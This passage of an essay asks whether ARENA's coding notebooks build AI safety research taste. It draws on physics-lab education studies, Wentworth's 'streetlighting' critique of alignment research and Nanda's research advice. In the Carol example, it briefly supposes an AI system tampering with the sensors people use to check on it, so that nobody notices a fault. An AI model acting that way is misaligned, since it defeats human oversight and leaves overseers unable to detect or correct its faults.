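The benefit of the lab was the average difference score of the students who took it minus the average for those who didn't. Suppose the lab group averaged 78% on the lab-related questions and 74% on the rest, while the other group averaged 70% and 66%. The lab group did better on both kinds of question, but the average difference score is four points in each group, so the lab's benefit is zero.

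Across all nine courses, Holmes and colleagues found that labs had an average benefit of 0.24 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.67, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On conceptual questions alone, the benefit was −0.62 points, with a standard error of 1.58, so there was no sign that labs helped students understand the ideas either. The method would miss any learning that spread from the lab to the rest of the course, but the researchers thought it optimistic to expect this, given how poorly learning usually transfers.

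The physics lab research doesn't show that ARENA's exercises teach nothing. The physics students had usually met the content in lectures before the lab, whereas ARENA teaches its content mainly through the notebooks. Following a lab recipe also takes less thought than writing and debugging a function. The explanation for why the labs failed is more relevant to ARENA than the failure itself.

In *Examining and contrasting the cognitive activities engaged in undergraduate research experiences*, Holmes and Wieman (2016) interviewed 32 physics students in nine focus groups during the students' summer research projects. They compared what the students said about research and lab courses with a list of eight tasks that experimental physicists perform, from setting goals to presenting results. The students described performing nearly all of these tasks in their summer projects, but the only thinking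 they reported in structured labs was analysing data and checking whether they could finish in time. The students said research was valuable because they could make their own decisions and had time to go back and fix things.

These students attended an elite university, and interviews can't measure how much anyone learned. But their description of structured labs fits a simple explanation that Holmes and Wieman (2018) give in *Introductory physics labs*: the person who designs a traditional lab has already made all the interesting decisions. Making them required her to think hard about the physics, and she wrongly assumes that students following her instructions will think about it too. The notebook on the GPT-2 small circuit has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

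### Practising decisions in a structured course

The best evidence for transfer in this literature comes from a course that was still highly structured. Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015, *Teaching critical thinking*) changed a first-year physics lab so that students repeatedly had to compare two sets of measurements, or measurements with a theory, and then decide what to do about the result. About 130 students took the new version. The control group was the previous year's class, which was about the same size and had done the same experiments in the traditional way.

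In one experiment from labs of this type, students time a pendulum released from two different angles. According to the textbook formula, the period should be the same for both. Students' first measurements usually agree with the formula, and in a traditional lab they would write this down and leave. Here they have to make the measurement more precise and work out for themselves how to do it, perhaps by taking more trials or timing more swings. As their uncertainty shrinks, a small difference between the two periods appears, because the formula is only an approximation. The students then have to design an experiment to find out whether the difference comes from a mistake they made, air resistance or the formula itself.

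Holmes and colleagues gradually withdrew the instructions to compare and improve, and by weeks 16 and 17 both groups had identical instructions. More than half of the students on the new course still proposed or made changes to their methods, and they were 12 times more likely to do so than the control group. In the week 17 experiment, the theory didn't quite fit good data. More than three-quarters of the new group noticed the disagreement, about four times the share in the control group.

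About a third of the students went on to a second-year lab with different instructors and longer, more complex experiments. There, 40% of those from the new course correctly explained why a theory failed to fit their data, compared with 10% of the control group. This is convincing evidence that the skill carried over to a different course a year later, but the study had two limitations. The researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, although the two years' classes had performed equally well on tests of physics concepts. The researchers also judged only students' written work, and the control group may have discussed more than it recorded.

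The students carried over a habit of questioning a result and trying to improve it, which is part of tactical taste. So set exercises can train some research judgement, provided they leave the judging to the student. According to Holmes and Wieman, both their labs and traditional ones give students structure, but in their labs the instructions list which decisions to make and the students make them.

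An ARENA notebook could do the same. Instead of being given the corrected comparison sentences for the GPT-2 small circuit, the learner could choose her own, get the result that nearly misled Wang and colleagues, and then explain it. Exercises in later weeks could leave out the reminder that the comparison needs thought. This would take longer than the present exercise, and she would cover fewer techniques.

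Good habits acquired this way may be fragile. Holmes, Kumar and Bonn (2017) found in *Toolboxes and handing students a hammer* that similar labs generally improved how students reasoned from data, but the improvement disappeared when the instructions cued them to carry out a procedure. A notebook with function templates and tests contains many such cues. A learner who would question a strange result in her own project may not question one when her code has just passed a test.

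An activity labeled open-ended may not require much thinking either. *Bridging the Science Practices Gap* analyzed laboratory materials and found that most of those at two fairly open levels of inquiry asked students to plan an investigation but not to justify the plan. The research question was usually already set. A sprint could easily have the same problem if a busy mentor supplies the question and looks only at the results.

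### How far a skill can travel

The commenter sturb also cited the poor results of research on transfer between domains, which is a fair summary for distant domains. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviews studies of whether chess, music and working-memory training improve general abilities or school performance. The benefits were smaller in better-designed studies and almost disappeared when the comparison group had done some other engaging activity.

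Interpretability exercises are much closer to interpretability research than chess is to school mathematics. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, suggested judging the distance between two tasks on several dimensions, including subject, setting, purpose and the time between them. By these standards, using TransformerLens on a new model a month after the course is close to the exercises, because the library is the same and the purpose is similar. Designing an experiment to distinguish between two explanations is further away, because the notebook usually did that for the participant. Deciding whether interpretability is the right approach to a safety problem is further still, since the exercises include little like it. The research on far transfer is therefore a good reason to doubt that ARENA's exercises teach strategic taste, but not that the course teaches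 engineering fluency.

Studies of expert scientists suggest the same. Price, Wieman and colleagues (2020), in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, interviewed experts and described how they solve problems as a series of decisions. When the researchers tested people on such problems, experts responded consistently, while students' responses varied widely with their education. The students' responses seemed to depend more on "what decisions they have had practice making" than on the content they had seen. If this holds for AI safety, ARENA's newer topics will improve participants' judgement only where they also give participants more decisions to make. There is less evidence from teaching. The researchers had tried courses in which students made and justified such decisions and got feedback, and described the results as encouraging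 but preliminary.

### When novices need guidance

*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues that beginners learn better from explicit teaching and worked examples than from finding things out for themselves. This is a serious argument against rushing people into open-ended work. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, so a beginner searching for a way to solve an unfamiliar problem has little capacity left for learning the general method. An expert doesn't have this difficulty, because she already knows many of the patterns and can treat each one as a single item. The paper also warns against assuming that the best way to learn a science is to imitate the people who practise it.

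Hindmarch thought something similar about sprints for beginners. Someone who doesn't yet understand the residual stream and has a week to produce a finding about it may spend four days struggling to use the library and learn very little about research. With a notebook, she meets the difficulties one at a time.

Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning* that Kirschner and his co-authors had lumped together very different methods. They argued that good inquiry teaching gives students plenty of guidance through prompts, well-chosen problems and explanations when they need them. The physics results fit this reply, since the students who did best had detailed instructions that their teachers slowly removed. The results also fit part of the original argument, that learners need less guidance as they learn more.

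Physics educators haven't agreed on how much guidance to give students. Descamps, Tobin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from pendulums*, compared the pendulum labs they had designed at three American universities. They shared a theory of learning and wanted students to experience real experimental science, but two of the labs included instructions on experiments and statistics, while the one at Tufts University left almost everything to the students. They attributed the differences partly to what they expected of the students at each university. They didn't compare how much students learned, so the study can't show which version worked best.

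*Sense of agency, gender, and students' perception in open-ended physics labs* (2020) argues that teachers can't give students control over their work just by removing structure, because students also need the motivation to use that control and the belief that they can. This supports Lester's view that a course should build confidence. A participant who doubts that she can do research may spend an unstructured week waiting for instructions.

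### From undergraduates to ARENA's participants

Unlike the first-year physics students, ARENA's participants are selected, motivated adults, and many have already done research. They are likely to already have habits such as questioning a surprising result, so a course designed to teach those habits would probably produce smaller gains than those in the physics study.

ARENA participants also have more time than the physics students, but it is more concentrated. Agarwal estimated about six hours of work a day at ARENA, or about 120 hours over the four taught weeks. The physics students had a three-hour lab each week, or at most about 50 hours by week 17. ARENA has enough hours to include exercises on decisions, but less time between them, and a participant who makes a poor choice on Tuesday is studying something else by the following Monday. The physics students returned to the same kind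 of decision for months while the prompts faded.

Hindmarch and Agarwal disagreed about whether participants are beginners, but the answer varies within a cohort. A software engineer may need no help with the code but a lot with experimental design, while a neuroscientist with a doctorate may need the reverse. The case for guidance applies to whatever a person is new to. The engineer and the neuroscientist would both probably do well with notebooks on the unfamiliar parts and a sprint soon afterwards. Lester favoured roughly this combination when he suggested five weeks of ARENA followed by a few week-long sprints. Someone who has already finished MATS has much less reason to start with the notebooks.

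All of this evidence is about judgement within a project. The second-year physics students who explained why a theory failed were working on an experiment their teachers had chosen. Even the summer researchers, who did almost everything else that physicists do, all told Holmes and Wieman that their mentors had set their projects' goals. In two of the nine focus groups, students said they didn't know how researchers choose goals and wondered how anyone can tell whether a project is worth doing. A newcomer could likewise finish four sprints on a mentor's questions and still not know how to tell which questions are worth asking.

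## Do these courses steer people towards problems that are merely easy to work on?

The word "streetlighting" comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that most people in AI safety were doing the same thing by working on problems where progress was easy instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives.

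Wentworth didn't mention ARENA or any other coding course. He assumed that the field was streetlighting, linked to older essays, and asked anyone who disagreed to argue there, because he thought that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. His post tries to explain how the field came to streetlight, so it offers little to a reader who doubts that it does.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

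Most of Wentworth's explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two newcomers with computer science degrees, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a difficult question. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

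Funders can easily see that a researcher has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether it makes anyone safer, so they reward what they can see. After many such decisions, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems, without anyone having to be lazy or dishonest. Wentworth acknowledged that this could happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. His selection model therefore explains why a field might be full of easy work, but it can't show that the work is misdirected.

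He thought something similar happened inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly but also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt a theory that makes speed and safety seem compatible.

Wentworth thought selection was only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also drift towards easier problems. His example is Carol, who is studying the same problem as Alice. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would notice that anything was wrong, so researchers couldn't find the fault by trial and error or train the system to avoid it. Carol wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors. She can't see anywhere to start, and within seconds she flinches away and goes back to an easier question.

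In Wentworth's account, the researcher chooses an easy problem first and justifies the choice later. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem would be impossible without it. She may hope that solving an easier version will be useful progress, or that her work will make near-term AI safe enough to help with the rest. Most often, Wentworth thought, she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her treat it as if it is. He didn't expect arguing with her to help much, because she would soon find another justification.

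This account is hard to test, because a researcher with good reasons for choosing an easier problem might say many of the same things. Wentworth's closest thing to evidence was a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. As he understood it, they very reliably invented simplifying assumptions. One commenter doubted that researchers flinch in this way, since the field tends to reward people who point out new difficulties. Another replied that people used to admit it openly.

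### Recruitment and the limits of training

Wentworth mostly blamed recruitment. He believed that university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had been the main route into alignment for several years. He thought the clubs mostly attracted fairly typical science and engineering students, who didn't know enough to see a way into the hardest problems. He thought this took roughly the knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate. He had met people like this at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and thought they didn't avoid those problems because they could see where to begin. He meant knowledge rather than credentials, and has only an undergraduate degree himself.

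The alternative was to train people, which he had tried to some extent. He concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". If he is right, no change to ARENA's syllabus would help much, and Agarwal's research sprints would have the same limitation as the notebooks. But it would also be hard to blame the courses, because someone who can't find a way into a hard problem after five weeks at ARENA probably couldn't have found one before.

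Wentworth's evidence was his own experience of teaching people and meeting physicists, which selection may also have affected. People who attend a conference on alignment theory have usually found something in the field they can work on. Physicists who looked at the same problems and got nowhere would have had less reason to come.

### How a course could influence the choice

A critic who applies Wentworth's argument to ARENA has to show that the course changes which problems people choose. It might do this through the topics it offers, the tools it makes familiar, or the pressure to produce something within weeks.

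Coding exercises suit some topics much better than others because a notebook with tests needs a known answer. A problem on which nobody has made progress would be very hard to teach this way. ARENA also tries to follow demand. In its report on the seventh cohort, it said it hoped to hire a content developer to keep the course teaching "the most in-demand skills for impactful AI safety work". That is sensible for a course that helps people find jobs. But if employers and funders favour easy problems, as Wentworth believes, the course will pass that preference on to its participants.

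Participants' preferences seem at first to support the critics. When ARENA asked the 29 members of the seventh cohort for their favourite part of the curriculum, 15 named mechanistic interpretability, five reinforcement learning, four evaluations, four the capstone project and one the basics of neural networks. Each of these had a week, so teaching time doesn't explain the difference.

But participants' favourite week doesn't show which problems they would choose to work on. They may have preferred the better exercises, since members of the next cohort often found the evaluations material less polished than the material from earlier weeks. Interpretability wasn't the easy option either, as the seventh cohort thought it would have taken longer to learn alone than any other part of the course. Difficult material can still offer easy progress, though, and learners who get a striking plot within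 an hour may enjoy the work however much mathematics it involves.

Wentworth's own opinion of interpretability makes the tally even harder to use against ARENA. In the comments on his post, he said he thought 90% of interpretability work was poor but that the field's culture was close to what he wanted for alignment. He thought interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He was much harsher about AI control, so by his standards a course could steer people towards much worse work than interpretability.

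ARENA's guest speakers represented more than interpretability. McDougall, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, all from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, spoke during the interpretability week. But the two careers talks in capstone week came from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had also spoken in the evaluations week, and Shannon Yang of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Familiar tools might affect people's choices more than enjoyment does. After ARENA, a participant can try activation patching on a new model in an afternoon, whereas a project in an unfamiliar area might begin with weeks of reading. Even if she thinks the two projects are equally important, she has a reason to choose activation patching.

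Testing this requires knowing what graduates work on. ARENA's report on the seventh cohort covers career plans, but not the topics of capstones or later research. Employers and fellowships are weak evidence of those topics, since the four ARBOx participants whom Agarwal mentioned could have worked on very different problems during their fellowships. Liza Tennant, who took ARENA in 2025, was a Google DeepMind researcher when she returned to speak in the seventh cohort's reinforcement learning week. So not every graduate becomes an interpretability specialist, but one example can't show what most of them do.

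The spread of projects at MATS would also be hard to interpret because fellows work under mentors, so the number of interpretability projects depends heavily on how many interpretability mentors MATS has and how many fellows they accept. To look for an effect of ARENA, a researcher would need to compare fellows who took the course with similar fellows who didn't. The mentors they applied to would be more informative than the ones who accepted them.

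Participants have reasons to want quick results. By the end of the seventh cohort's course, 14 people were applying for jobs in alignment, 11 more planned to, and four were already in a hiring process. Nanda advises newcomers that public research is their best credential, and that a record of finished projects is the best evidence of research skill. Someone with a month to impress an employer would take a risk by spending it on a hard problem like eliciting latent knowledge.

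This pressure kept Bob in the field and pushed Alice out. The course adds to it by giving participants less than a week to finish a capstone, but most of it comes from fellowships, funders and employers. They don't all insist on positive results. Nanda often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, so Alice might have impressed him by explaining why her problem was so hard.

A commenter who shared some of Wentworth's worries thought new researchers give tractability too much weight because quick feedback is comforting. ARENA's participants get four weeks of tests that return results in seconds, and some may then find it harder to work for months without a sign of progress. Others may leave with enough confidence to try something difficult. ARENA's surveys measure participants' confidence but don't track what they later work on.

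Wentworth would probably worry more about the community around ARENA than about its notebooks. He wanted new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they wouldn't absorb its priorities. ARENA deliberately puts participants among people already in the field, and its seventh cohort rated the value of being in the London office at 9.9 out of 10. One participant said that conversations there had got them interested in "a few new research directions". Participants who know only one approach to alignment will benefit from meeting people who pursue others, though those people might also talk them out of an unusual idea.

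### What applicants already wanted

Any effect of the course could be smaller than it looks, because participants arrive with their own preferences. ARENA advertises through channels such as AI safety Slack groups and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, to reach people who already know something about AI safety. It selects applicants who are likely to work on safety and have strong technical skills, especially in programming, which it checks with a coding test. People who apply for a programming course and pass that test probably already prefer problems that involve programming. Even if nearly all of them went on to do experiments rather than theory, the course might not be the cause.

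Most of the seventh cohort had also largely decided on a field. Their average confidence that AI safety was right for them was 8.3 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 after it. They may have been much less sure which problem to work on, but ARENA's report doesn't give the topics they preferred before they arrived, so we can't tell how many of the 15 who liked interpretability best came to London because they already liked it.

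A short survey would help separate the two explanations. ARENA could ask participants before the first day which problems they would most like to spend a year on, then ask again at the end of the course and a year later. It could also ask applicants who narrowly missed a place the same questions. If both groups moved equally towards interpretability, the course probably wouldn't be the cause.

Comparing courses could provide further evidence. TARA dropped reinforcement learning to fit its timetable, while ARENA added AI control and alignment science in 2026. If course topics steer people, these changes should affect what graduates work on, although graduates' work could also differ because the courses attract different people.

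### Popularity and fads in interpretability

The most direct support for the idea that teaching materials influence people's choices comes from Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team and recommends ARENA's tutorials. 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2025, and according to its summary, he thinks interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, for three reasons. The subject is "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that technically minded people find very hard to resist. It takes less computing power to start than most machine-learning research. It also has better teaching material, including ARENA's tutorials and Nanda's own guides, than newer areas of safety.

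Nanda has little reason to exaggerate this, since he recruits people to interpretability and wrote some of the material. But people would find interpretability fascinating and easy to start even without ARENA. The tutorials may even be so good because people who find the subject fascinating are more likely to write exercises about it.

Nanda was also comparing interpretability's popularity with that of other safety research. He thinks AI safety as a whole has far too little investment, and that some people are much better suited to interpretability than to other research. By this reasoning, the field gains when a software engineer leaves an ordinary job for interpretability, but it loses when people choose interpretability who would have been just as good at AI control or scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge), both of which he considers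 neglected by comparison.

Nanda thinks people in interpretability often work on outdated problems. His guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, describes fads that were popular for a year or so, made some progress and revealed many limitations before researchers turned to other things. People who learn about the field from its papers may not realise that it has moved on. His examples include some of his own research. One concerns sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into simpler parts.

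| Line of work | Nanda's objection | What he still recommends | Seventh ARENA cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting small models trained on algorithmic tasks | Researchers already know this sometimes works, and the models are too artificial for deeper findings to carry over | Nothing specific | Not among the listed topics |
| Tracing circuits by intervening on heads and layers, as in the GPT-2 small study | Finding a circuit rarely led to deeper insight, partly because its components often had no single clear meaning | Learning activation patching, and using newer methods that trace more meaningful components | Taught |
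| Small improvements to sparse autoencoders, or simple demonstrations of them | They didn't transform the field as he had hoped | Using them as a tool, or trying substantially different methods | Sparse autoencoders taught |

Nanda recommends several of ARENA's notebooks on these subjects, including the one on activation patching, because the techniques are still useful. His criticism applies to what a graduate might do next. The imaginary participant who studied bracket-closing in GPT-2 small could easily spend the following months finding circuits for other small tasks. Nanda thinks that identifying a circuit is no longer enough unless it reveals something deeper about the model.

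Nanda tells people not to worry about fads in their first throwaway projects, which last a few days. By that standard, bracket-closing is a good capstone but would make a poor research programme. A participant whose capstone succeeds may be tempted to continue with it, because they will have working code, a result to show employers and an obvious next experiment. A teacher could reduce this risk by explaining which of the week's methods researchers still use and which questions they have stopped asking. Nanda may have done this when he spoke to the seventh cohort.

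Even experts find it difficult to predict which problems will remain worth working on. Nanda once hoped that researchers would completely reverse-engineer AI models, but by 2025 he thought this was probably dead. Sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet, but in his team's experiments a much simpler method, the linear probe, detected harmful requests better. A course that followed expert opinion a few years earlier could have sent people towards work that the same experts now discourage.

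### When an easy problem is the right choice

Three readers reassessed *The Field of AI Alignment* for an annual review of older posts on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. One agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, but argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct, because researchers should consider how likely they are to make progress when they choose what to prioritise.

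A simple calculation shows when this is a good defence. Let *V* be the value of making progress on a problem, and *p* the probability that a particular person will make that progress in a year. The expected value of her year is

*V* × *p*.

Suppose a researcher has a 1% chance of making progress on a hard problem with a value of 100, so the expected value of a year's work on it is 1. An easier problem has a value of 5 and she has a 60% chance of progress, so the expected value is 3 and she should choose the easier problem. If the easier problem had a value of only 1, the expected value would be 0.6 and she should choose the hard one. Someone who is streetlighting considers only *p*, the chance of progress, so she takes the easier problem in both cases and is right only in the first.

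Wentworth and his critics disagree mainly about *V*. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, suggested four promising lines of experimental work in the comments:

- training model organisms to study how alignment might fail;
- finding out why neural networks sometimes generalise well and sometimes don't;
- building reward models that stay reliable when another model tries hard to exploit them;
- scalable oversight.

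Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, at least in any form he had seen. If their value is close to zero, a high chance of success can't justify working on them. But if Gao is right about their value, a newcomer who can make progress on one has made a good choice.

ARENA raises *p* for the topics it teaches, so a graduate who picks one of them may be choosing well. But this gives the organisers more responsibility, because teaching one subject thoroughly can make it the best choice for someone who would have done equally well in another. The number of people already working on a problem also matters, since each additional person will probably contribute less. One commenter agreed that experimental safety research was valuable, but argued that another researcher would now add more to theoretical work, which far fewer people do.

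### Weak work, useful detours and a deadline

Gao was sympathetic to the claim that most experimental alignment work is streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy to work on), but did not think this meant the whole field had gone wrong. Gao argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao estimated that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast.

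Wentworth accepted this as a description of research in general, but objected that alignment's bad work was also its most influential. Gao answered that the same had long been true of AI research. By Gao's account, many researchers looked down on making models bigger because it wasn't novel, and the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power, went almost unnoticed when it came out. If Gao's account is right, a field can admire the wrong work for years and still make progress, as long as someone does the right work.

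Gao also used the history of AI to argue that working on easy problems can lead to progress on hard ones. Improving neural networks that processed language turned out to be a large step towards general intelligence, although it didn't look like a direct attack on the problem. Some language researchers had thought these networks were only imitating the surface of language and would never lead to real understanding, which was reasonable at the time because the networks often failed at basic reasoning.

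The comparison shows that an indirect approach can work, but not that any particular approach to alignment will. AI researchers could measure whether larger models were getting better at useful tasks, whereas alignment researchers can't yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most. Wentworth therefore proposed asking whether a piece of research is general enough to stay relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem, since that may require changes nobody can yet predict. He thought interpretability had a chance of passing this test, but most other experimental work didn't.

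Another commenter, closer to Wentworth's position, conceded that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from easy ones, but objected that this would take a very long time and that AI developers weren't going to wait. If this is right, the case against easy problems depends largely on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. A newcomer who expects to have decades can reasonably start with what she can do now, but one who expects to have a few years needs a much clearer idea of how her easy problem will lead to something important.

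### Who joins the field, and whose taste counts

The reviewer who defended tractability also said that Wentworth was wrong about several checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows, but gave no figures. ARENA's participants, at least, don't seem to have come straight from student clubs. In its seventh cohort, only one participant was still an undergraduate, seven had or were working towards doctorates, and seven had spent at least a year as software engineers.

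These figures weaken Wentworth's description of recruitment but don't refute it. Some of the cohort may have first heard about alignment in a university club years earlier. Wentworth also thinks a doctorate in most technical fields, including machine learning, provides less general technical skill than one in physics, so a list of degrees wouldn't persuade him. Examples of such people making progress on the hardest problems might persuade him, but he and his critics disagree about what counts as progress.

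The same reviewer thought that 80% of the post was Wentworth complaining that the average alignment researcher's taste differed from his own. Another dismissed its account of researchers' motives as armchair psychologising. Both comments were harsh, but the one about taste raises a real difficulty. A critic who accuses a graduate of streetlighting must believe that another problem would have been a better use of her time, which is itself a judgement of strategic taste. Nanda might think she had joined a crowded area and should have considered AI control, while Wentworth would be more worried if she switched to AI control.

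The most favourable reviewer found the descriptions of streetlighting, flinching and recruitment insightful, but disagreed that researchers must confront the whole problem. This reviewer argued that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if both are sufficiently well developed. The reviewer also suggested that the field might do better to pursue a deep scientific understanding of AI than to organise itself around solving one big problem. On this view, a participant who loved interpretability week has a good reason to keep working on interpretability, even if she can't explain how her work would make a superhuman system safe.

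But the condition about well-developed taste is hard to meet for somebody who has just finished her first course. Nanda encourages newcomers to practise following their curiosity, but warns that it will often mislead them at first. After five weeks on questions that other people chose, a graduate may be curious mainly about more questions of the same kind. She will have to pursue a few of them before she can tell whether her curiosity leads her to good problems.

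## How could running experiments build research taste?

Neel Nanda thinks people acquire research taste by making research decisions and seeing how they turn out. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network at the start of training, which guesses poorly at first and improves with many varied examples, in this case of decisions and their results. Talent matters too, but he thinks researchers mostly learn their taste, and that beginners needn't worry about lacking it.

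The best argument for teaching people to code first is that engineering fluency should help their judgement develop sooner. Someone who can test an idea in an hour will see the results of far more decisions in a year than someone who needs a week.

### What experience adds to judgement

Nanda describes research taste as a mix of quick intuitions about what looks promising, explicit knowledge of the subject, a sense of which open questions matter, and enough conviction to persist when experiments fail.

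ARENA's notebooks teach much of the explicit knowledge. For interpretability, Nanda's list includes how a transformer works, what activation patching and other common techniques can reveal, and the linear algebra behind them. A researcher who knows these things can reject an implausible explanation before spending a day on it. So the notebooks contribute something to taste even when someone else has made all the decisions.

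Experiments also correct overconfidence. Nanda finds that people generally become convinced of their ideas long before their intuitions justify it. He often mentors newcomers who are too attached to a flawed idea, and seeing a few exciting ideas fail tends to help them a lot. He suggests writing down a prediction and the reasons for it before starting a project, then comparing the prediction with the result.

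Nanda bases this on his own research and his experience as a mentor, not on a comparison of teaching methods. He wrote *How I think about my research process*, the first post in his series on the subject, for people in interpretability. He hoped it would also be useful in other empirical sciences with short feedback loops, where researchers learn soon after making a decision whether it was a good one.

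### From debugging to good ideas

Nanda sorts research skills by how long a learner has to wait for feedback on them.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing experiment code, running and debugging it, interpreting the result of one experiment |
| Days | Understanding the subject's main concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, deciding whether to continue or change direction, recognising a bad idea without trying it |
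| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Some of these skills have harder versions in which feedback takes longer to arrive. A learner can read a plot within minutes, for example, but may not discover for weeks that the result had another explanation.

Engineering fluency belongs almost entirely in the top row. Having good ideas, which Nanda calls the core of research taste, is in the bottom row. Tactical taste includes skills from the first three rows, so parts of it also develop slowly. A researcher needs weeks to find out whether she is good at choosing the next experiment, presumably because she often can't tell that she has wasted her time until she sees where the investigation leads. Participants on a five-week course will get only a little practice at this.

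Nanda advises people to learn the skills with short feedback loops first, because these improve fastest and provide a base for the others.

### From notebooks to two-week sprints

Nanda recommends that learners spend no more than a month on the basics of interpretability. He says they should write a transformer from scratch and then do the essential parts of ARENA's interpretability notebooks, where they learn to use a library, look directly at a model's activations and patch them. He tells them to skip material ruthlessly, since ARENA has far more than they need, and to move on after a month even though they won't feel ready.

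Learners spend the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. People often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, so Nanda wants learners to get used to working without a plan. They should make a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick enough. After two hours without learning anything, they should change their approach, and after two or three dead ends they can choose another problem. Once they have a hypothesis, they spend five minutes listing the ways it could be false and design experiments to check them. When the project ends, they spend at least an hour working out which decisions were mistakes.

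The learner then does sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each, she drops the project unless it is going very well, so any longer project builds on work that has already shown promise. Nanda waits until this stage to ask people to practise having ideas and to think harder about whether a project is worth doing.

ARENA fits the beginning of this plan. Its interpretability material covers much of Nanda's month of basics, and a capstone is about the size of one throwaway project. But Nanda expects people to learn the craft of research by doing several of these small projects, and a participant who stops after ARENA has done only one.

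*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) gives figures for how quickly an experienced team can work. The advice is for highly experimental research on language models, such as scalable oversight, not for interpretability. Perez tells collaborators to keep the experiments they run often to about 16 hours, so that they can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and prepare the next one during the day. If a run takes longer, they can use a smaller model or test on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of the full set. A collaborator who is doing really well can discuss an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked.

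Perez also gives rough weights to what he looks for in a collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, day-to-day direction for 10% and high-level direction for 10%, with the rest for communication, teamwork and similar qualities. He often sets the direction himself when he works with junior people, so he needs less strategic taste from them, and the low weights for direction don't show that it hardly matters. He calls project selection important but leaves it out of his practical advice. He thinks most people could become at least good at the things on his list with 6 to 18 months of effort, which is much longer than any of the courses.

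### How many results does a learner see?

An illustrative calculation shows how much practice different kinds of work might give. Suppose a learner works six hours a day, five days a week, and consider three periods:

- **A five-week course.** She spends 20 days on notebooks, designing one experiment of her own every two days, and four days on a capstone, designing three a day. That makes 10 + 12 = 22 experiments.
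- **A month of mini-projects.** She does five projects of four days each and designs three experiments a day, making 60.
- **A year of three-month projects.** She does four projects of 60 working days. Each includes 45 days of larger experiments, at one a day, and 15 days of writing up, so she designs 180 experiments in the year.

She also learns something about her choice of problem each time she finishes a project.

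| Period | Experiment designs with feedback | The same for a fluent engineer | Problem choices with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-week course | 22 | 34 | 1 |
| Month of mini-projects | 60 | 120 | 5 |
| Year of three-month projects | 180 | 360 | 4 |

For the fluent engineer, suppose that coding and debugging used to take two-thirds of her working time on each experiment, and that she now does them four times as fast. The time she needs per experiment falls to

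1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

of what it was. She can therefore do twice as many experiments, except in the notebooks, where the exercises leave her no more to design than before.

Over a year of three-month projects, fluency gives her 180 more results that can teach her about experiment design, but no more that can teach her about problem choice. If she instead kept to 45 experiments per project, they would take 22.5 days and writing up would still take 15, so she would complete six projects in the year instead of four. Even if writing code took no time, she could complete only eight.

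Fluency increases the number of mini-projects more, since she could finish each in two days and fit ten into the month. But she would learn only whether a problem yields something interesting within two days, which is weak evidence about whether it deserves months of work.

She gets the most practice per week from the mini-projects. She designs 15 experiments a week in them, compared with between four and five on the course and just under four in the year of long projects. This supports both Nanda's advice to do many small projects before a large one and the proposal to add research sprints to ARENA.

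Some results are more informative than others, but the calculation treats them all equally. Nanda points out that a researcher can learn much more from a project than whether it succeeded. A researcher who works out whether a failure was due to bad luck, poor execution or a bad choice of problem may learn more from four projects than a less reflective one would from ten.

### Contact with the material

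Olah would agree that discussion alone can't teach taste. "You can't have research taste in a vacuum", he wrote in *Research Taste Exercises*. He thought a researcher needs theoretical knowledge and close familiarity with the work, and that she can get this familiarity by helping with someone else's project or doing short ones of her own. This is a good reason for a course on choosing problems to include experiments, but it doesn't mean that experiments are enough to teach taste.

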